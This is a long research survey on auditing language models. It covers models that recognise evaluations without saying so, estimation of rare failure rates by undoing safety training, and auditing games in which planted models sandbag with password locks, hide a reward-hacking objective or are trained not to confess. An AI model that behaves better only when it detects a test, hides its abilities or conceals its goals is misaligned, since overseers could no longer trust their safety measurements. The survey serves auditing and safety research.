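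A fall in unprompted remarks about being tested does not prove that a model's awareness of tests has fallen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

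An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for signs that the model recognizes a test even when its answers don't mention one, but the methods are still unreliable. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on six open-weight models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, the probes ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real one over 70% of the time in every model. But the probes' scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers didn't mention one.

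It is hard to judge such probes because nobody knows for sure when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. When the instructions stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The researchers then tried ten probes and two other kinds of interpretability tool on the model's activations from before the symbol appeared, but none predicted it reliably.

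### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. Researchers can check this by changing the model's internal state without changing the prompt. They find a direction in the activations much as Anthropic did for its sleeper agents, but they use pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an evaluator. They then steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations while it works on a test.

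Hua and colleagues studied a model that had learned to write Python code in a particular style only during tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), steering the model towards the "real user" side of the direction that separates tests from real use made it behave in a test as it did with real users. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and that changing such directions altered safety-relevant behaviour.

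Heidari and colleagues measured how steering changed what open-weight models wrote about being tested. On a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test), steering towards the "evaluator" side raised the average score by up to 0.7 for an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters and up to 0.2 for one with 32 billion. The largest increase for each steered model ranged from 0.2 to 1.5. These results show that steering affects what a model writes about tests, but they do not show whether it makes the model more dangerous outside them.

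Other researchers have changed the written reasoning instead, with mixed results. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness of the test was removed and decreased when it was added. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so an auditor can't apply a correction factor from one study to another model. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being tested.

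### Why more queries don't remove the bias

Suppose a model fails on one real request in 1,000 (p = 0.001), but recognises a fraction a of the auditor's tests and never fails on those. If the failures are spread evenly over the prompts, the auditor will on average measure a failure rate of (1 − a)p instead of p.

| Share of tests recognised | Rate the auditor measures | Queries to see one failure (95%) |
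|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 45.5% | 1 in 1,835 | 5,500 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

A larger sample reduces the random error but not the bias, so the estimate converges on the wrong number. In the last row, 3 million queries without a failure would appear to put the failure rate below one in a million, a bound that is a thousand times too low.

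If a model recognised about half the tests, as Opus 4.6 did when asked, the measured failure rate would be about half the true one. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in estimating rare failures. The error is much larger if the model recognises nearly all the tests, or mainly the ones likely to make it fail. For example, a crude request for weapon instructions may look like a benchmark question and also carry most of the risk. If the model mainly recognises tests like this, the auditor can't correct the estimate by dividing by 1 − a, even if a, the share of tests recognised, is known.

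Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences, or may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills.

### Realistic tests, real logs and internal access

An auditor can make tests harder to recognise, and can measure the improvement by asking models to distinguish the tests from real use. On a group of benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, three leading models labelled an average of more than 83% of the questions as tests.

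In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a method that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. The user's messages are genuine, but the earlier replies still come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that the style of those replies affects whether a model takes the conversation for a test, even when they replaced the last nine messages. An outside auditor also needs recent conversations, which usually only the company has.

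Logs of real use avoid the problem because they record what the model did with actual customers. Even if the model mistook some customers for testers, the log still gives its true failure rate. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, the trained model added its symbol to 14.8% of real conversations, so such mistakes may be common. A random sample from the logs also covers whichever version the company was running, as long as the company hands over complete logs. But customers encounter the failures before the auditor does, and reading their conversations raises privacy concerns. Logs also can't be used to audit a model before its release.

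For a model that isn't yet public, the auditor can run the same tests with and without steering and compare the failure rates. This requires white-box access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need such access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends giving evaluators more time and access, and asks policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable. Evaluators embedded in the company could use both its logs and its internal tools.

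A rise in failures under steering is evidence that the original test was too favourable, but steering can also cause failures by damaging the model. Heidari and colleagues got empty replies from Qwen3-32B at some steering strengths. The auditor should therefore steer by the same amount in random directions to see how many of the extra failures come from disturbing the model at all. If steering changes nothing, the model may be safe, or the auditor may have used a direction that doesn't control how the model responds to tests.

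## Estimating failure rates with weights and activations

Measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10% takes about 100 million randomly sampled outputs, because almost all of them are harmless. An auditor who can see or change a model's internals can instead use importance sampling, which means deliberately making failures common and then correcting the estimate for that change.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

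Let P(x) be the probability that the model produces output x for a given prompt. Let Q(x) be the probability that a second source of outputs, called the proposal, produces it. The proposal could be a copy of the model with some of its safety training undone. The failure rate p is the sum of P(x) over all failing outputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)], with both sums over failing outputs x.

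The second sum is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal, where each failure counts as its correction factor P(x)/Q(x) and each harmless output counts as zero. To estimate it, the auditor draws n outputs from the proposal, adds up the correction factors of the failures and divides by n. This estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives every possible failure a nonzero probability.

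Suppose a model fails once in a million outputs, and the proposal makes every failing output 10,000 times as likely, so that one output in 100 fails. Each failure then has a correction factor of 1/10,000. In 10,000 draws the auditor expects 100 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. With 100 failures, the relative error is 10%. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices for short exchanges, that precision would cost $240, compared with $2.4 million for random sampling.

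Judging also takes less work. If an AI judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, a person has about 110 flagged outputs to check, of which 100 are real failures. With 100 million random outputs, there would be about 100,000 false alarms. The person still has to check the flagged outputs because harmless outputs have an average correction factor of about 1, so ten uncorrected false alarms would add one in 1,000 to the estimate, which is a thousand times the true rate. Internal access doesn't replace the person's verdict, because the verdict depends on facts outside the model, which is also the reason behind Wang's theorem on calibration.

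### When the proposal misses some of the failures

The example assumes that the proposal makes all failures more likely by the same factor. Suppose instead that the model fails in two ways, A and B, and that B accounts for 90% of its failures. The proposal raises the rate of A to one output in 100 but leaves B at its original rate of nine in ten million.

In 10,000 draws, the auditor will again see about 100 failures, all of type A, and will estimate a rate of one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate. Repeating the procedure usually gives nearly the same number, so the estimate looks precise. In about 0.9% of runs, a type B failure turns up, and its correction factor of about 1 pushes the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but a single run is unlikely to be close.

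Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance that separates the two sources of error. Solved for the number of draws that give a relative error e, it becomes

n = (1 − r + D) / (r e²).

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and D is the variance of the failures' correction factors divided by the square of their mean. With r = 0.01, e = 0.1 and equal correction factors, D is 0 and n is 9,900. In the example with two kinds of failure, D is about 9,000 and n is about 90 million, so the proposal saves almost nothing.

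It is hard to keep the factors even for long outputs, because each output's factor is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 10% too high at each of 50 tokens, the product is 117 times too high. The auditor also can't measure D reliably, since the proposal rarely produces the failures with the largest factors. Yang and colleagues warn that evenness among the observed factors doesn't show that the proposal covers unseen failures.

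### Rare inputs to small models

Much of the later work builds on a test from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They tested transformers with one, two or four layers on random strings in eight styles, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or Spanish words, drawing each token independently. A model "failed" if its next token was one particular target token. The models always output the highest-scoring token, so each input either always caused a failure or never did, as with the concentrated pharmacy chatbot.

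Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and style to get reference values. They chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 65,536 model calls. Random sampling with that budget usually finds no example of the target.

Two of their methods use importance sampling over inputs. The simpler one uses gradients to measure how much each token at each position raises the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often, choosing each position independently. The second takes a random walk through the space of inputs, changing one token at a time and using gradients to pick promising replacements, as GCG does. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

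A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, estimates the failure rate from the model's last-layer activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for inputs that cause failures. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many of those would produce the target token.

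Suppose the target appears only when both parts strongly favour it, and each part does so once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the target appears once in 100 million inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly not include one that produces the target, but it will include, on average, about 6.5 strong examples of each part. Pairing every first part in the sample with every second part gives about 4.3 billion synthetic combinations, of which about 43 produce the target, which matches the true rate.

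The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) factor by which each method's estimates missed, converted from the squared logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | What it uses | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | Nothing | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score gap | Output scores | 11 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Last-layer activations | 7 | 9 |
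| Importance sampling, independent tokens | Gradients | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Gradients | 6 | 5 |

The baseline is a constant guess rather than random sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. Both kinds of importance sampling clearly beat the constant guess, and the random walk held up best as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition also beat the constant guess, but by less. Extra samples improved that method only up to a point, which shows that the two parts of the activations are not independent. However, it can reuse one set of activations for every target, while importance sampling has to start again for each.

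An auditor should expect larger errors than these, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the methods' estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor wouldn't have those probabilities. They propose a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero without the adjustment. On the same models, they found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest targets because it never found an input that produced them.

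Parulekar and Liu's own method searches among activations instead of inputs. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the last-layer activations on ordinary inputs and draws synthetic activations from it. Like RareTrap, it then moves towards the failure in steps, keeping the activations that come closest to producing the target token. It needs the last-layer activations and the final part of the network, which turns them into token scores, but no backward passes through the whole model.

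The new method beat quadratic logit decomposition at all three model sizes when scored by squared logarithmic error. The ranking reversed under scoring rules that heavily penalize underestimates, because quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate. An auditor who is most worried about false reassurance might prefer it for that reason. The new method sometimes produced severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal strings, where the fitted distribution didn't match the real tails. It can also count activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certification that a model is safe.

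Importance sampling over inputs is also limited in audits because it requires the probability of each input in real use. Wu and Hilton could calculate these probabilities only because they had defined the input distribution themselves, and nobody has a formula for the probability of what customers type. They suggest using a separate generative model as the source of inputs, but then the estimate holds only for the prompts that model generates. Parulekar and Liu's method avoids this problem because it needs a sample of inputs but not their probabilities.

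### Retraining the model to fail

Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate its elicitation probability. Here the auditor can calculate P(x) exactly from the model's token probabilities. The activation-altering method of Angell and colleagues takes this approach, and its 10- to 20-fold saving was for failures with probabilities around one in 10,000.

Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, fine-tunes a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. Because a rare failure gives almost no examples to learn from, the training uses a substitute score that has a gradient, such as the log-probability of a word that the failure must contain. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, growing stronger when the correction factors become too uneven and weaker when they are even enough. After 300 rounds of training, the auditor samples from the copy and corrects the result.

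They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. For most events, the "failure" was a given token appearing somewhere in the output. For GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens and event rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, about 1,100 draws put 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Random sampling would have needed about 92 million draws. Including training, the method reduced computing time by a factor of about 950.

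The savings were much smaller for events that required three words. When the words could come in any order, estimating the rarest event, with a rate of about four in a million, took 196 times fewer samples than random sampling but only 11 times less computing time. For common events, the training takes more computing time than it saves. The method used about 146 times as much computing time as random sampling to estimate an event with a rate of 0.7%. For three words in a fixed order, the two methods took equal computing time at a rate of around three in 100,000.

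A substitute score is also harder to define for an agent's harmful action than for the appearance of a word. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a score based on the delete command. This score also rewards attempts to delete data without the permissions, but that only wastes some samples. Leaving one method of deletion out of the score is much worse, because training may then make that method rarer in the copy, and the estimate will leave it out, as it did type B in the example above.

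### Undoing the safety training in steps

If safety training made a failure rare, the difference between the models before and after that training can be used to make the failure more likely. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this without any further training. Suppose that at some position the odds of a bad token against a good one are 1 to 1,000 in the base model and 1 to 10,000 after fine-tuning. Moving one step past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one, raises the odds to 1 to 100, and a second step raises them to 1 to 10. To sample at any strength α, the auditor combines the two models' probabilities at every token, with the base model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = −1.

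The auditor has to choose a strength at which failures are common but their rate hasn't begun to level off. Measuring how far the output probabilities have moved from the base model's is enough to find it, and requires no judging. The auditor then judges a single batch of 1,024 outputs at that strength. Reichherzer and colleagues get the slope from this batch alone, while earlier work, including the LessWrong post on predicting rare failures, judged outputs at several strengths and fitted a line through the results.

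The failure rate F(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. The slope of each probability is the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so dividing the total by F(α) gives

slope of log F(α) = average, over the failures, of the slope of log P_α(x).

The auditor can calculate the slope for each sampled failure from the two models' token probabilities. If 12% of outputs fail at α = 4 and the average slope is 2, the estimate for the fine-tuned model, five steps back, is 0.12 × e^(−10), or about one in 180,000. Over that distance, small errors in the slope change the estimate substantially. A slope of 2.2 instead of 2 would lower it by a factor of 2.7.

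Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code. In one case, the model failed by comparing two secret values with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each short-expression case took about 3,600 outputs, most of which were not judged. In the equality-test example, direct counting took a few hundred thousand outputs to measure both versions of the model.

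The same batch can also be used for importance sampling, and the study shows how this estimate can go wrong when the proposal misses real failures. In one programming task, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of about one in 8,000, but none of those failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. Importance sampling gave an estimate that was 1.3% of the true rate, with a 95% interval that reached only 2% of it. In another task, a single rare failure in the batch pushed the estimate to 11 times the rate found by counting. The straight-line estimates for these two tasks were off by 31% and 14%.

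But the line also gave poor estimates, an eighth of the true rate on one target and five times the true rate on another. It did worse than importance sampling when the amplified model reproduced nearly all the kinds of failure that the real one produces. An auditor can't tell whether it does so without the direct counts that the method is meant to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but they can both miss something even when they agree.

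### Copying promising replies

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample every token from the original model, so they need no proposal distribution. The auditor pauses the replies partway through, groups similar ones and uses more of the budget on the groups that look likely to fail.

Suppose 100 partial replies fall into a harmless-looking group of 90 and a suspicious group of 10. The auditor drops some of the first group and copies some of the second, so that each group has 50. Each reply in the first group now represents 0.9/50 = 1.8% of the total probability, and each in the second represents 0.1/50 = 0.2%. If five replies from the suspicious group end in failure and none from the harmless-looking group do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.2% = 1%. The estimate is right on average however the auditor forms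 the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it noisier.

Liu and colleagues group replies by their activations early on, when the text reveals little, and later by the judge's score for the partial text. On TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, they estimated the chance of a toxic story, which was about one in 80,000 for one prompt. The better groupings needed about half as many samples as random sampling. Grouping by the judge's score alone, which requires no activations, needed more than twice as many as random sampling. With 14,336 samples, even the better estimates were typically off by more than the rate itself.

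They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests, though the Llama failures were fairly common, from about one in 400 to one in 26.

The main advantage of this method is that the auditor can reuse the samples if the definition of failure widens. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. Their activation-based estimates from the old samples stayed within about 2% of the new rate on average. Two methods that had built proposals for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because those proposals rarely produced the newly included stories.

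All three fixed-prompt methods estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. To get an overall failure rate, the auditor has to average over many prompts, and training alone in Yang and colleagues' method uses 38,400 outputs per event. Repeating it for 1,000 prompts would take 38 million outputs, over a third of the 100 million needed to measure a one-in-a-million rate by random sampling. If the failures come from one rare kind of prompt, the auditor also has to include prompts of that kind, and better sampling of the outputs doesn't help find them.

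### Reading the failure rate off the weights

ARC hopes to estimate a failure probability without running the model on any inputs. Its approach, called mechanistic estimation, is to start from a description of the input distribution and calculate from the weights how each layer changes it. Quadratic logit decomposition is an early step toward this, although it still starts from a sample.

Wu and Hilton use the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits, to show why this kind of estimate could work where search can't. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling would estimate the string's probability as zero. But anyone who knows how the function scrambles its input can treat all strings as equally likely and estimate the probability as 1 in 2^256.

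ARC's matching sampling principle is, roughly, the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same computing time, provided the estimator also gets a suitable description of the structure that training has put into the weights. For rare failures, an auditor would need a method that does better than random sampling, because guessing zero already has a lower squared error than a random sample of fewer than 1/p outputs.

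In 2026, Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC reported such a method for one special case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a simple network in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method applies to wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, and it can outperform sampling even for rare events in which an output crosses a threshold.

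The calculation is possible because each unit in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so its total closely follows a bell curve. The method tracks the mean and variance of these totals from layer to layer, along with higher cumulants, which describe departures from a bell curve. For example, if the final output follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the auditor can calculate that it exceeds 4.75 on about one in a million inputs without sampling any inputs.

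The departures from the bell curve matter because this calculation is very sensitive to small errors when the event is rare. If the true standard deviation were 0.95 instead of 1, the output would exceed 4.75 only about 0.29 times per million, so a 5% error in the spread makes the estimate 3.5 times too high.

Trained frontier models differ from this case in much more than size. Training makes units depend on one another in ways that random weights don't, and a transformer's attention layers multiply activations together as well as adding them. The distribution of text has no simple formula, and each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The failure also needs a formal definition. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define it, for example by whether GPT-4 finds a bug in the code, but the estimator would then have to analyse both models. Wu and Hilton's activation-based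 method was less accurate than importance sampling even on trained transformers with only four layers.

If mechanistic estimation worked on large models, it could help with models that behave well only when they detect a test. Wu and Hilton propose describing a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive in use. The estimator would then check whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on that distribution, without anyone having to write a convincing test.

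### What an interface would have to provide

Some of these savings require very little access. To get reference values for their tests, Yang and colleagues added up the probability of the target token at every position in an ordinary output, stopping once the token appeared. The average of this sum over many outputs is exactly the chance that the token appears at least once. If the token has a probability of two in ten billion at each of 50 positions, a single output gives an estimate of one in 100 million. An interface that reports the probability of any token the auditor names would be enough, but one that lists only the five most likely tokens would not. The method works only for failures that the auditor can define by one token or, with more effort, a few.

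| What the interface provides | What the auditor can use | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any chosen token | The sum used by Yang and colleagues for reference values | 2.6 billion parameters |
| All token probabilities for two versions of the model | The stepwise reversal of safety training by Reichherzer and colleagues | 8 billion parameters |
| Activations, and the ability to continue a partial reply | The copying method of Liu and colleagues | 8 billion parameters |
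| Last-layer activations and the final part of the network | Quadratic logit decomposition and the method of Parulekar and Liu | Four layers |
| Gradients for input tokens | The importance sampling of Wu and Hilton | Four layers |
| Fine-tuning with a custom objective, and output probabilities before and after | Iterative unalignment | 2.6 billion parameters |
| The weights themselves | Mechanistic estimation | Wide random networks |

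A company could offer any of these while keeping the model on its own servers. Only mechanistic estimation requires access to all the weights, and even that calculation could run on the company's computers.

An ordinary fine-tuning service, which trains a model on examples the customer uploads, doesn't provide everything that iterative unalignment needs. The auditor could upload invented examples of the failure and use the resulting model as a proposal. The correction would be valid if the service also returned the probability of each sampled output under both the original and the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned model might produce only the kinds of failure in the uploaded examples, and the estimate would then miss any that the auditor hadn't thought of.

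## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

Most of the methods described so far start with a failure the auditor has already defined. To see whether more access helps auditors who don't know what is wrong with a model, researchers plant a flaw in it and count how often the auditors find it. They call this an auditing game.

In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different levels of access investigated a language model that the researchers had trained to conceal its objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing high scores in training instead of what the scores are meant to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

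This result can't show how much access matters, because the teams may also have differed in skill. Even if four teams are equally skilled and one fails by bad luck, there is a one-in-four chance that it will be the team with the least access. Training data can also confuse the comparison, because a team that receives it along with the weights might find a planted objective by searching the data alone. To separate the effects of the weights and the data, an experiment also needs auditors who have only the weights and auditors who have only the data.

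### A game about hidden ability

Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tests, but Oak did so only on a set of hacking puzzles.

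The other three models were benign. The red team had given two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on activations, but it couldn't fine-tune the models or use gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three benign models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not benign. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it also cleared Oak, which it had correctly accused in the first phase. That left it right about two of the five models, while random guessing would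 get 2.5 right on average.

The black-box methods failed partly because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability helped Cedar less than they helped Yew. The probes, which used evidence from inside the model, did better and consistently gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to make much use of them.

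The blue team did better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. With only transcripts and prompts, it caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and accused no benign model. The success of black-box auditing therefore depended heavily on how the red team had built the models. The main game can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning access, because the same team had already spent 160 hours on the same models before it got that access.

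### Fine-tuning as an audit tool

A little fine-tuning can bring out a hidden skill because it only has to stop the model from giving poor answers to ordinary prompts. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations often suffice. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's answers, often worked too, but less reliably.

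For each test, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, trained the suspect model on it many times, and kept the version that scored highest on the test. This fully restored Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking puzzles, so Taylor and colleagues did so after the game. Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 8 points from the blue team's prompting.

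But the password raised Oak's score on those puzzles by only 13 points. An auditor who took the 35-point gain as a measure of hidden ability would have overestimated it almost threefold. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about solving the puzzles as well as removing the sandbagging.

Training can also raise the scores of models that hide nothing. One benign model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to accuse it. Most models scored almost perfectly at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

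Keeping the best-scoring version also biases the score upward. On a test of 100 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If an auditor tests ten equally good versions and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Testing the chosen version on new questions would remove this bias.

As a control, the auditor can train a model known to be benign on the same demonstration. The blue team's benign reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks, which reduced the team's confidence in the method. Training the models on one test and measuring them on another didn't distinguish them either. The reference model improved on reasoning tasks after training on a coding example, and Oak didn't improve on the hacking puzzles after training on other tests.

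Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning helps an auditor find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, even if the training adds some of the ability, because an attacker with the weights could train the model too. The resulting improvement is much weaker evidence that the model, or its developer, was hiding something.

### Comparing tools with the same auditor

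AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI auditor, so the auditor's skill stays the same while its tools change. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models.

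The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives its average success rate with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
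| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied prompts, runs them on the audited model and returns all the results. All three techniques differ from normal chat, and a company's interface may not allow them.

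The five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost 4 points for models with the stronger training. Steering towards honesty hurt the auditor's performance partly because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

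The best tool also depended on the behaviour. In one group of models, ordinary chat exposed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. A white-box tool that describes activations in words exposed it in 14, and a black-box tool with a helper in 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, the model made up users from Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

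That success came from information about the training data leaking through the outputs. Text completion similarly did best on models trained on documents, finding the behaviour in up to 86.6% of runs. A black-box auditor can therefore gain some of the benefits of seeing the training data without being given it.

AuditBench limited how much the auditor wrote, but not how many queries the audited model answered. One short request to a helper could produce many queries, whereas in ordinary chat the auditor had to write each one itself. Some of the helpers' advantage may come from more queries rather than better ones, so the ranking might differ for an auditor who pays for every query.

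### When every auditor gets the same queries

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) held the number of queries fixed. They trained 720 small language models to follow secret rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. Every auditor saw the same ten random inputs with the model's answers and had to predict its answers to other inputs. Some auditors also received the output of one white-box tool for those ten inputs.

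The researchers also varied what the models said about their own decisions. Some gave no explanation, some explained the true rule, and others confidently explained a false one. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with 90% confidence intervals of about two percentage points either way.

| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
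|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a related white-box method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Nothing, but a program that assumes the right kind of rule | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model's explanations of its own behavior were truthful, asking for them worked best. Otherwise, gradients and relevance patching gave a modest advantage, and the other white-box tools did not reliably help. Relevance patching helped more when there were fewer queries, with a gain of about 10 points when the auditor saw only three answers.

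The last row shows the value of background knowledge. The program searched for decision rules that fitted the ten answers, without access to the model's internals. It did about as well as gradients because it started with the form of the rule.

Zhong and colleagues didn't let the auditors choose their queries, which probably put black-box auditors at a disadvantage. Suppose a rule uses only one of the ten fields, and the auditor has one input that gets a yes and another that gets a no. The auditor can copy half of the fields from the second input into the first and see whether the answer changes, which shows which half contains the deciding field. Repeating this with the remaining fields identifies the deciding field in at most four queries. With random inputs, the auditor has to wait for a useful comparison to occur by chance.

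Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 163 medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, age or gender. An AI auditor had 15 turns per investigation and chose its own queries, and each use of a white-box tool used up two turns. All three white-box tools helped with the race bias, but for the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The researchers chose to count each tool use as two turns, and a different number could change which tools are worth using.

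### Weights against queries in small networks

Several studies from November 2026 used networks small enough for an AI auditor to read all the weights. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. Each network had 433 weights and biases. Given these numbers but no queries or code, the auditor found the flaw in 16 of 18 networks, including all 15 with broken or shifted rules but only one of the three with hidden triggers.

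The same auditor, given up to 150 queries and no access to the weights, found the flaw in all five of the networks it was given that had a broken or shifted rule. It again found one of three triggers. It took two to three minutes per network, while reading weights often took tens of minutes. The triggers worked only when a structure was missing and the tumour volume was within a narrow range. About one random request in 400 met both conditions, so 150 random requests would have had a 31% chance of including one. Running about 400,000 requests through each network and comparing the decisions with the written rules separated every flawed network from the healthy ones. This check took 0.4 seconds for all the networks together.

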